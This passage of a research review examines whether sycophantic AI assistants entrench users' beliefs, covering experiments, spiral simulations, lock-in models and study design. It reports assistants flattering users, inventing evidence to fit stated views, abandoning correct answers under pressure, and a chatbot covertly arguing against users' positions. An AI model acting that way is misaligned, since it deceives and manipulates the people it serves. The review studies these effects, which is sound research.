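Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of an assistant running on GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, while the default had none of these instructions. In the study, 200 Americans each discussed three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics.

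In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly disputed each version's answers to factual questions. The first column of figures below gives the share of answers that were still correct at the end. The other columns give the share of discussions in which people's opinions moved away from neutral or their confidence fell.

| Version | Answers correct after pressure | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
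|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The strongly agreeable assistant gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure, yet people who talked to it were no more likely to strengthen their opinions than people who used the default. Opinions changed in 36 to 39 per cent of discussions, depending on the version (p = 0.671). Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, again with no detectable difference between versions. The study had no group without a chat, so that rise could come from the assistant or from spending a few minutes on the topic.

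The clearest difference was in how often people lost confidence. This happened in roughly 20 discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and five with the default. The odds were about five times as high with the accuracy-first assistant, with a plausible range of 2 to 14. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Confidence also fell more often with the strongly agreeable assistant than with the default. This is odd if agreement protects confidence, but it may be chance.

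Users of the accuracy-first assistant were also less likely to move away from neutral (19 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the default assistant). Either protection against entrenchment or ordinary persuasion could explain this difference. The accuracy-first assistant's users moved towards disagreeing with the proposals more than the default assistant's users did. If most people initially favoured the proposals, an assistant that argued against the proposals would move many people back towards neutral, whatever its effect on opponents.

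Extra agreement may have made little difference because the default assistant was already so agreeable. On three standard tests, it matched the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral. The default may already do most of the harm that sycophancy can do, or agreement may do little at any level. A group with no chat would help show which. Conlon and Schwardmann had such a group, and even their more sycophantic assistant did not push choices further apart than having no chat.

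Users were less satisfied with the accuracy-first assistant than with any other version. They rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable one. But they did not rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the default. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people also preferred agreeing chatbots to disagreeing ones. People may dislike being contradicted more than they want extra agreement.

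### When GPT-4 tried to strengthen views

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* provides the strongest evidence against the idea that agreement entrenches people. In this preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 was instructed to either strengthen or weaken the view each person had stated on an issue such as housing, immigration or economic policy. A comparison group had a non-political conversation. The attempts to weaken views lowered people's confidence in them for up to 21 days. The experiment found no evidence that the attempts to strengthen views worked.

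Sevi and Mekik's *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It* appears to describe the same experiment, but more cautiously. They report that confidence fell by about 4 percentage points after three rounds of conversation, among 1,293 adults across both waves of the survey. They say GPT-4 reduced confidence "more reliably" than it strengthened it, which does not rule out a small strengthening effect.

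The two accounts also describe the comparison group differently. According to Sevi and Mekik, GPT-4 engaged neutrally with its members' views. If so, they also spent time stating and discussing a political opinion, which may have made them more confident. The experiment would then show that encouragement raises confidence little more than a neutral conversation about politics does, but not that such conversations leave confidence unchanged.

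Firm political views can still become stronger. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* describes an experiment in which voters chatted for about six minutes with a bot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Those whose bot supported their own candidate held stronger attitudes afterward. Although this experiment tested persuasion, it suggests that people who have already taken a side can sometimes move further toward it.

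*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 1,983 Democrats and Republicans wrote down their view on an issue they cared about, then discussed it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with the person. The chatbot's party and whether it agreed affected how people felt about the parties, but had no detectable effect on how extreme their own positions were.

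Kim and colleagues measured those positions by asking people how much they agreed with a summary of their own view, which they had just checked and could edit. Most people presumably started near the top of that scale, so agreement could raise their scores only a little. That would not explain why disagreement failed to lower them.

### Arguing against an AI

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) found that defending a view against an AI opponent left people less entrenched in it, even though repeating a view and resisting attacks on it could entrench it. In the study of 527 Americans, some people argued for their own position on an issue such as postal voting while GPT-5.1 argued against it. Others had to argue against their own position while the AI defended it. A group of 58 wrote essays for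 or against their own position without an AI.

People who argued for their own side with the AI moved about 0.2 standard deviations further towards the opposing side than those who argued against their own side. They also moved 0.43 standard deviations further than people who wrote an essay for their own side, though the essay group was too small for a precise estimate. Their feelings towards people on the other side also improved, but the improvement had disappeared by the second session two weeks later.

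The AI was opposing people's arguments, so this is not evidence that an AI can support people's arguments without entrenching them. The people who heard it defend their real opinions softened less, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing a knowledgeable AI defend what they already believed discouraged them from reconsidering it. But these people were also trying to argue the other side, and 17 per cent of them failed to do so. The study therefore shows that opposition can moderate people, but provides much less evidence about the effects of agreement.

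In a small experiment reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each student then spent about five minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, which always opposed them, always agreed with them or gave one argument on each side. Afterwards, 16 of the 27 students whom the chatbot opposed had changed their answer, compared with 9 of the 27 it agreed with and 9 of the 29 who were given both sides.

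Significantly more students changed their minds when the assistant opposed their view than when it was balanced. A summary table in the paper also reports significantly more change with opposition than with agreement, but the main text reports no significant difference, and the counts support the main text (p is about 0.056). The more serious problem is that students could only agree, disagree or take no clear stance. A student who went from mild to passionate agreement would not have counted as changing, so this measure could hardly detect entrenchment.

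A later stage of the experiment is more informative because it comes close to testing resistance. After talking to the chatbot, each student discussed the same question with a member of the research team, who argued against the student's side and gradually worked towards a consensus. Students who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement with this opponent in 49 per cent of exchanges, compared with 39 per cent after the balanced chatbot and 31 per cent after the opposing one. If the chatbot's agreement had made students more resistant, they should have agreed with the opponent less often. But they may have picked up the chatbot's agreeable manner without becoming easier to persuade.

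Disagreement may still entrench some people's views. After reading the conversations in their defence spending experiment, Wise and colleagues suspected that people with more extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot opposed them. The average effects in these studies are mostly in the opposite direction, but an average can hide a small group that reacts differently.

### Why do the results disagree?

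Findings differ partly because studies use different comparison groups. Studies that compare agreement with disagreement tend to find large differences, because the difference includes the effect of disagreement. Agreement may appear to do very little when compared with a neutral conversation, since the neutral conversation can raise confidence too. Rathje and colleagues come closest to testing this explanation, because their experiment included an agreeing chatbot, a disagreeing one, an uninstructed one and a conversation about pets. Their results show that the choice of comparison can nearly double the apparent effect on extremity.

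The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Ryu and colleagues would have found almost nothing if they had recorded only people's choices. Studies that record only positions, such as those by Kim, Zhu, Song and their colleagues, could therefore have missed an increase in certainty.

But neither explanation resolves the sharpest conflict. Rathje and colleagues found that agreement raised certainty, while GPT-4's attempts to strengthen people's views did not raise their confidence. Both experiments measured certainty with direct questions and covered immigration. According to one of the two accounts, the GPT-4 experiment also had a non-political comparison group, like the conversation about pets.

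Ceiling effects could account for some of that conflict. Suppose ten people rate their certainty out of 100, and six of them are already at 100. An agreeable chat that adds 5 points to each of the other four will raise the average by only 2 points, while a disagreeable chat that takes 5 points from everyone will lower it by 5. This would make beliefs look easier to weaken than to strengthen. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that ceiling effects explained why choices drew closer together, but they tested this mostly on decisions about money and other unfamiliar tasks. For political certainty, researchers could look separately at people who started well below the maximum. If agreement strengthens their views but not everyone else's, the ceiling is a good explanation.

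What the assistants wrote may matter more. The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues suggests that an agreeing chatbot needs to supply facts to make people more extreme. If GPT-4 mostly encouraged people or repeated arguments they already knew, it would have given them little reason to become surer. Rathje and colleagues also used different models, GPT-4o and newer systems, which may find better supporting facts. Coding both sets of transcripts for new supporting facts would be an easy way to check.

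The subject of the conversation is another plausible explanation, but there is little evidence on it. Rathje and colleagues found effects across four political issues, and Ryu and colleagues found no significant differences between their three dilemmas, but neither study compared politics with private life. In a personal quarrel, the assistant has only the user's account, and the user may never have properly heard the other person's side, whereas most people with a firm view on gun control have heard the opposing case many times. Agreement could easily entrench beliefs more in the quarrel. To show this, an experiment would have to give people the same agreeing assistant for both kinds of conversation and include a comparison group that had no chat.

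## Does the effect build up over repeated use?

Most work on whether entrenchment builds up over months is still theoretical. Two mathematical models describe how it could happen, one for a single user and the other for all users of the same AI. Few experiments have lasted longer than one session. One that tracked certainty over three weeks found no increase, even with a sycophantic assistant.

### How a rational user can spiral

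In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues cite his case and the Human Line Project's count of almost 300 similar ones as examples of what they call delusional spiralling, in which long use of a chatbot leaves someone dangerously confident in an outlandish belief. Case reports can't show how common this is or whether the chatbot caused it, so the researchers built a model to test whether sycophancy could cause it even in someone who reasons perfectly.

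The user in the model is unsure about a claim, for example that vaccines are dangerous. Suppose they are in fact safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states a view, choosing at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The assistant privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing the wrong way.
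3. The assistant reports one piece. An impartial assistant picks it at random and describes it accurately. A sycophantic one gives whichever report will most increase her belief in the view she has just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The simulated user knows how reliable the evidence is, but she thinks the assistant picks it at random. A report pointing to danger therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and a report pointing to safety divides them by 1.5. She starts at 50 per cent. A run counts as a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99 per cent belief in the false claim within 100 rounds. This takes twelve more reports of danger than of safety, since she needs odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130. With an impartial assistant, her chance of ever reaching 99 per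 cent is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)¹², or less than 1 per cent.

With a sycophantic assistant, what she says affects what she hears next. The table gives the chance that the next report points to danger for an assistant that is impartial in every reply and for one that is sycophantic in every reply, calculated from the settings above.

| Her belief that vaccines are dangerous | Impartial | Sycophantic, true evidence only | Sycophantic, can invent evidence |
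|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% | 90% |

When a user says vaccines are dangerous, the assistant that can use only true evidence can find a piece that supports her 64 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent when she says they are safe. While she is undecided, she gets no more misleading reports than she would from an impartial assistant. But once she is more than about 71 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, most reports support that false claim, and each round makes her more confident on average. About 9 per cent of users will get three misleading reports at the start, which is enough to take them past that point.

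As in the sampling account, the user's only mistake is about how the assistant chooses its evidence. Repeated rounds add feedback, because a few unlucky reports change what she says, which changes later reports.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from 0 to 100 per cent of replies. Catastrophic spirals became significantly more common when just 10 per cent of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic and the assistant could invent evidence, half of the simulated users became practically certain of a false claim. The researchers also tried an assistant that invented evidence at random, whatever the user had said. It caused fewer spirals at every level, so false information alone doesn't explain the result.

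### What the spiral depends on

The evidence in this work comes from simulations, in which the rate of catastrophic spirals ranged from almost zero to one half. Simulated users who began with more confidence in the truth spiralled less often. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University article, is therefore wrong to describe the work as a proof that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed", however sceptical the user is at first.

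In the model, the user also has no other source of information. Torres could have talked to a friend or read a newspaper, and an occasional impartial report can matter a lot near the tipping point. When the assistant is limited to true evidence and fewer than about 42 per cent of its replies are sycophantic, even a nearly convinced user moves back towards the truth on average, so she can spiral only through an unusual run of bad luck.

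Another assumption is that every round brings new evidence. This is reasonable for a subject with new headlines every day, but Marcus's assistant will eventually run out of new arguments for rent control. A perfect reasoner would ignore arguments she had already counted, so her certainty would then stop rising. Real people may keep growing more certain, since repeating a view can make it more extreme even without new evidence.

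The user's trust matters too. In the simulations where the user knew the assistant might be sycophantic, she also tried to estimate how often it was. When the assistant could invent evidence, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial assistant only if 10 to 50 per cent of its replies were sycophantic. Above that, she noticed that it kept agreeing with her and stopped relying on it. An assistant limited to true facts still caused extra spirals whenever 20 per cent or more of its replies were sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50 to 70 per cent of the time, but they treat it as only a rough guide.

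The model is probably too reassuring because it assumes that the user states each view in proportion to how strongly she believes it. She therefore sometimes voices the view she doubts, which gives the assistant regular chances to supply evidence against the one she favors. A user who always stated the view she favored would not give it those chances. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends the model to users who have biases of their own and enjoy flattery. In the extended model, users' opinions have two stable states, one of them delusional.

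### When the model learns from its users

The assistant in these simulations never changes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) considers a larger loop in which the AI also learns from its users. Companies train models on what people write and prefer, the models repeat the beliefs in that data to users, and the next version learns from what the users write afterwards. The hypothesis is that this loop will eventually make a whole population confident in false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift.

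In the formal model, many people try to estimate an unknown number, and each takes noisy measurements of it. At every step, an AI combines everyone's current estimates and broadcasts the result. People then combine the AI's estimate with their own, giving more weight to the more confident one, as measured by precision (one divided by the variance). They treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own. They therefore count their own beliefs twice, and the AI includes their inflated confidence in its next estimate.

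The group locks in to a false estimate if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ is how far each user trusts the AI's. Suppose there are 100 users and both kinds of trust are 0.2. If every user becomes more confident by one unit, the AI gains 100 × 0.2 = 20 units, and each user gets 20 × 0.2 = 4 units back. Confidence quadruples on each trip around the loop, while new measurements add to it only at a steady pace. Early errors soon outweigh everything people learn later. If both kinds of trust are 0.05 instead, each user gets back only a quarter of a unit. The echo then dies away and everyone's estimate approaches the truth.

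With 100 users, even slight trust meets the condition for lock-in, as long as it exceeds 0.1 on both sides. But this depends on the AI adding up its users' confidence as if each user were a separate source of evidence. If it treated them as a single pooled opinion, giving each a weight of 0.01, lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person may shrink as a group grows. They add that lock-in is also countered by people checking facts and by models gaining abilities from sources other than human opinion.

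To see how the loop might affect opinions, the researchers used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person held a view taken from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model acted as an expert, reading everyone's views and broadcasting a summary. The simulated people then revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust the expert. On all four topics, opinions converged towards one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In a debate about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from around the midpoint to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

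Nothing new happened in that simulation, so the simulated people got no fresh evidence that could move their beliefs back. They were also all copies of the same model, which may have made them more likely to agree with one another than real people would be.

Lock-in is nearly the opposite of polarization. If Nadia and her neighbour both came to rely on an AI that repeated the average view, their views would move closer together. Both could still be entrenched, because they would be surer than their evidence warranted, but a study that measured only whether people's views moved apart would miss this.

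### Did new versions of GPT narrow what people wrote about?

Qiu and colleagues looked for early signs of lock-in in WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models on a site that gave access to ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity is how much of the tree lies between two concepts picked at random. It ranges from 0, when the concepts are all identical, to 1, when they are all unrelated. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

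If the loop were narrowing people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the trend on the days the site switched to a newer version of a model, reasoning that most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downward at all three switches they had data for.

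The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new version changes more than the model's learned opinions. It may attract users by being better at some tasks, or lose users who have other needs. It may also write differently, and people's follow-up messages often reuse words from the last answer. A model that gave more uniform answers would therefore make those messages more uniform too, without changing anyone's beliefs. News events near a switch could have the same effect, and with only three switches, coincidence is hard to rule out. GPT-4 was also missing from the data for four months.

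Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually to check whether a changing mix of users had caused the drops in diversity. Diversity fell after new versions in all six variants of this analysis, but the fall was statistically significant in only two, and not on the main measure (p = 0.07). They call their evidence preliminary and say they are not yet sure why the drops occurred.

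Even if new versions did cause the drops, what fell was the diversity of what people wrote about. Someone who asked about abortion every day for a month would lower that diversity whether they were becoming more certain, changing their mind or writing an essay.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

Direct evidence about certainty requires asking the same people repeatedly. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did this with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a group that had no AI conversations. Those assigned to an AI had twelve conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks, about personal matters in which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

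The neutral version was stricter than an ordinary assistant. After GPT-4o had drafted each reply, a second step removed any remaining praise or agreement.

People felt more certain of their perspective after talking to the sycophantic assistant than after talking to the challenging one, but not significantly more than after talking to the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. As in many single conversations, disagreement made a clearer difference than agreement. Intellectual humility was almost the same in the sycophantic and neutral groups.

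This is evidence against a simple build-up, in which each agreeable conversation makes people a little surer. However, people could choose a different topic each time, so the ratings did not follow one belief for three weeks. Someone might feel as sure on Monday about leaving a job as they do on Wednesday about avoiding a cousin, but those ratings would not show how twelve conversations about the job would have affected their certainty. The assistant also kept no memory between sessions. The group without an AI answered only the first and last surveys, so there were no session-by-session certainty ratings from that group for comparison.

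People's sense that the assistant understood them did grow, most steeply in the sycophantic group. By the end, this group was nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the assistant as from friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70.

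These changes could later affect beliefs. The spiral depends on the user hearing little from anyone else, and people who find an agreeable assistant as good as a friend may ask their friends less often. The sycophantic assistant did not reduce the time people spent with others, so there is no sign of isolation so far. But in a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. If people can choose their assistant, those who most like being agreed with may choose one that agrees with them more.

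### Five days with an assistant that remembers

An assistant that remembers its user could in principle repeat her views back to her week after week. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied memory, but for only five days and without measuring certainty or opinions on contested questions. In this Google DeepMind experiment, 992 people talked with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the AI received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third received no information about the user.

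People felt closer to the AI each day and found it more competent and useful, whichever version they had. They also became more willing to take its advice. Memory did not speed up any of these changes. People given either personalized version were less willing to take the AI's advice after the first day, though those whose version had the questionnaire profile largely caught up.

Since everyone talked to an AI, some of the daily increase may come from getting used to the task. If the growing willingness to take advice is real, the same one-sided answer could have more influence in the fifth conversation than in the first. Testing this would require measuring beliefs. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which followed people through weekly chats for a month, also tracked how they saw the chatbot. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) did measure beliefs, but only in a single session,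 and lists the effect of repeated exposure as an open question.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The longest of these experiments tested persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

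Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

The most likely reason for the gap is that people received less persuasion from the covert chatbot. It had to wait for an opening, and someone who mostly wants recipes and help with emails will rarely bring up economic policy, whereas the open conversation was about the policy from the start. Similarly, an assistant that agrees with everything its users say about politics can't do much to entrench their political views if they hardly ever mention politics. Experiments in which everyone has to discuss gun control therefore probably overstate the effect on the average user.

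The experiment provides less evidence about what ordinary chatbots do over eight weeks, because all three groups used one. Any entrenchment from ordinary use would have affected all of them and largely cancelled out of the comparison.

Slow entrenchment might also differ from slow persuasion because it works with the user's view instead of against it. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, only the attempts to weaken views had a detectable effect, which lasted up to 21 days, although one might expect strengthening them to be easier.

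How long a gain lasts matters as much as its size. Suppose a weekly chat with an agreeable assistant raises someone's certainty by 4 points, about what Rathje and colleagues found after one conversation. If half of the accumulated gain fades before each new chat, the total will be 4 points after the first chat, 6 after the second and 7 after the third, but never more than 8. If only a tenth fades, the total can approach 40. The limit is the gain from one chat divided by the share that fades between chats. This calculation assumes that every chat adds as much as the first, which is unlikely once the user has heard the best arguments. Nobody has measured how fast a belief fades after an assistant has strengthened it.

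The people most at risk are probably those who keep returning to one subject, such as a grievance against a sibling, a theory about their illness or a supposed discovery in physics. They raise the subject themselves, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for an opening, and few of them will have heard a good case for the other side. We would learn almost nothing about them from an average over 3,160 people and one economic policy.

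## Which study designs separate entrenchment from persuasion?

To separate entrenchment from persuasion, a study must record which side each person started on and compare the conversation with another activity. That is enough to show whether the conversation reinforced people's views. Showing whether the reinforcement was justified requires further tests that use new evidence or questions with known answers.

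### Splitting a change into two parts

Suppose researchers ask people to rate their support for rent control from 0 to 100, then randomly assign half of them to discuss it with an assistant. Equal numbers start on each side. Compared with similar people who had no chat, supporters move up by 4 points and opponents move down by 2. Call these changes S = +4 and O = −2. Then:

common shift = (S + O) ÷ 2 = (4 − 2) ÷ 2 = +1

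own-side shift = (S − O) ÷ 2 = (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3

The chat moved people 1 point towards supporting rent control, which is persuasion, and 3 points towards the side they started on, which is reinforcement. These shifts add up to the original changes: 1 + 3 = 4 for supporters and 1 − 3 = −2 for opponents. A study that reported only the average change would detect the 1-point persuasion effect but miss the 3-point reinforcement effect.

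The average change is even more misleading when the groups are unequal. If 80 per cent of participants were supporters, the same chat, which moves supporters up 4 points and opponents down 2, would produce an average change of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 points and look like successful persuasion. Persuasion can also look like entrenchment. If the assistant persuades everyone to move up 3 points and 80 per cent are supporters, the average movement towards people's own side is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 points, even though everyone moved in the same direction. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by calculating the average change for each side separately and then weighting the two sides equally.

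The same two shifts can have different causes. If supporters moved up by 6 points and opponents did not move, both shifts would be 3. The assistant might have persuaded everyone and also reinforced each side's existing view, or it might have made an argument that only supporters found convincing. People who start out undecided can help distinguish these explanations. They have no side to reinforce, so they should move up by about 3 points if the first explanation is right.

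Researchers have to group people by the answers they gave before the conversation, and group the comparison participants in the same way. Extreme answers tend to drift back towards milder ones, and subtracting the comparison group's change removes that drift. Researchers can analyse certainty without this split, because how sure people are doesn't indicate which side they are on. They can test whether people who had the conversation became surer of their original view than people who did not.

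### What should the conversation be compared with?

A study participant who discusses rent control with an assistant answers the same survey twice, uses a chatbot, spends ten minutes thinking about rent control and reads some arguments. Each comparison group has only some of these experiences, so the difference between it and the chat group measures the effect of the missing ones.

| Comparison group | What it shares with the chat | What the difference measures |
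|---|---|---|
| No task | Answering the questions twice | Everything about the chat, including time to think |
| Unrelated chat | Using a chatbot | Discussing this topic |
| Thinking or writing alone | Time spent on the topic | What the assistant adds |
| Fixed balanced text | Reading both sides | Asking one's own questions and getting answers adapted to them |
| Web search | Looking things up | Choosing a chatbot over a search engine |

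The simplest comparison is with a no-task group. In two of the public deliberation events that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses, the comparison group only answered the two surveys and did not see the briefing material. Conlon and Schwardmann also used a no-task group. This comparison measures the total effect of a conversation, including the mere thought effect.

Using an unrelated chat as the comparison removes any effect of simply using a chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues chose travel partly because half of their topics were about chatbots, and using one might have changed people's views on those topics. The unrelated topic needs to be chosen carefully. In *Just the Facts*, the comparison chats were about firefighters, pets or the American medical system, and the last of these may be relevant to someone who believes in a medical conspiracy.

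A control group that writes about the topic alone has as much time to think as the group that chats. If both groups' views become equally extreme, the mere thought effect, in which thinking about a topic makes views more extreme, is enough to explain the change. If only the chat group's views become more extreme, the assistant probably contributed to the change. Few studies of AI and belief have included a writing group, although one is easy to add.

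Comparing a conversation with a fixed text can show whether conversing matters, beyond the information received. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner prefers to stay. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed to help them think without recommending anything. Others read a fixed AI-written text. A questionnaire then measured how much weight people gave to personal goals compared with social obligations. All three chat groups moved towards personal goals, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more than the readers did. According to the study, this is a shared shift produced by assistants that were told not to advocate anything.

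However, the fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, whereas the live assistants could bring up new ones, so the difference could come from what the assistants mentioned rather than from the exchange itself. A better comparison would give each reader the assistant's half of somebody else's conversation on the same topic. Both groups would see the same material on average, but only the people who talked to the assistant would have chosen the questions.

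*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* has a similar problem. Conversations with two versions of GPT were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than messages written by the same models. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the messages were 200 words long.

Comparing chatbots with web search helps someone decide which tool to use, but it is a poor way to find out whether chatbots entrench beliefs, because search may entrench them too. If both tools raised people's certainty by 5 points, the difference between the groups would be zero. The tools can also take different amounts of time. In the study by Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, chatbot users spent an average of 479 seconds on the task and search users spent 329.

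### A "neutral" chatbot with instructions to agree

The name of a comparison group can be misleading. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) asked 811 Americans how much their government should support Ukraine, on a seven-point scale with the current level of support in the middle. The study excluded people who chose the middle. The rest talked for up to six minutes with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version tried to persuade them to choose the middle option, and the other served as the comparison.

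In the introduction to the September 2025 version of the paper, Walter says the comparison chatbot "confirms participants' existing views". In the December 2025 version, Walter says it has "a neutral conversation about the topic". But both versions print the same instructions to the chatbot, which were to make sure people "leave the conversation with stronger confidence in their chosen stance" and to avoid any argument that might make them reconsider. By the definitions used here, it was an agreeing assistant, not a neutral one.

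Walter sensibly had the comparison group discuss Ukraine as well, to allow for the effect of thinking about the war. But an agreeing chatbot may also affect beliefs, and if it moved that group's views away from the middle, the persuasive chatbot would look more effective than it was.

This probably made little difference to people's positions. In the comparison group, 84 per cent did not change their answer, 9 per cent moved towards the middle and 7 per cent moved away from it. The gap between liberals and conservatives grew from 1.80 to 1.84 points. In the group with the persuasive chatbot, 33 per cent moved towards the middle and the gap fell from 1.86 to 1.58 points.

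The same figures illustrate the decomposition on real data, with liberals and conservatives as the two sides. Compared with the agreeing chatbot, the persuasive one moved liberals down by 0.23 points and conservatives up by 0.09. The common shift is therefore −0.07, a slight move towards less support for Ukraine. The own-side shift is −0.16, which means each camp moved back towards the other. An average over everyone would have shown almost no effect, although the chatbot did much of what it was supposed to do.

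The choice of comparison matters more for certainty. The two groups started out about equally certain (76 and 75 out of 100). Afterwards, people who talked to the persuasive chatbot were slightly but significantly less certain than the others, and Walter concludes that the chatbot made them less certain. But the other chatbot had instructions to make people more certain, so it could have produced some or all of the difference. A third group that wrote about Ukraine without a chatbot would have shown how much each chatbot changed people's certainty.

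The comparison group's positions barely moved, but this does not rule out that agreement entrenches people. An agreeing chatbot that cancelled people's usual drift back towards the middle would appear to have no effect.

### Every user has a different conversation

Random assignment makes groups comparable on average before the conversations start, but users then take those conversations in different directions. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) give the example of a therapist and an internet troll who talk to the same chatbot, which has been instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll responds with an insult and makes it worse. The differences in personality that led to different conversations may also affect the opinions that the researchers want to measure.

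Fresh and Shin show that randomization identifies the effect of being assigned to one assistant rather than another, including everything that typically follows from that assignment. Randomization alone does not identify the effect of something that happened during the conversation, such as a one-sided answer.

Suppose 100 committed users and 100 curious ones talk to the same assistant. Whatever it tells them, the committed users become 6 points more certain and the curious ones 1 point more certain. But 80 of the committed users ask leading questions and get one-sided answers, while only 20 of the curious users do. Researchers who read the transcripts will find that users who got one-sided answers became 5 points more certain on average, since (80 × 6 + 20 × 1) ÷ 100 = 5, and that the others became only 2 points more certain. The 3-point difference looks like an effect of the one-sided answers,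 but it arises only because more of the users who got them were already committed.

For the same reason, researchers can safely divide people by the side they took before the experiment, as they do when measuring the own-side shift. They can't safely divide people by what they said during the experiment, for example by comparing talkative users with quiet ones.

Researchers can measure the effect of one-sided answers by randomizing the answers. When Marcus asks how rent control helps older tenants, the system could answer him and, at random, either stop there or add the strongest objection he has not yet heard. Marcus has already revealed his leaning by then, but it doesn't affect which reply he gets. Fresh and Shin point out that the result applies only to the moments when the researchers intervened. The two replies may also differ in length or tone, which could have their own effects.

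A study can also let users pick from a fixed menu of questions, so that many people have the same exchange. This makes comparisons easier but removes much of the back-and-forth that distinguishes a conversation from a leaflet.

Researchers could also randomly assign people to an agreeing or an ordinary assistant and use that assignment to estimate the effect of one-sidedness, a method called instrumental variables. It works only if the agreeing assistant affects beliefs through one-sidedness alone. This assumption is hard to defend, because an agreeing assistant also tends to praise people.

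The opening message is easier to control. Rahman and colleagues had everyone send the same first message, which revealed no opinion, so that the assistants would have nothing to agree with. A study of entrenchment could have all users open with the same question but randomly assign half of them to state their view with it. If the own-side shift is larger among users who open with their view, the assistant's tailoring to that view is probably part of the cause.

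### Was the stronger belief justified?

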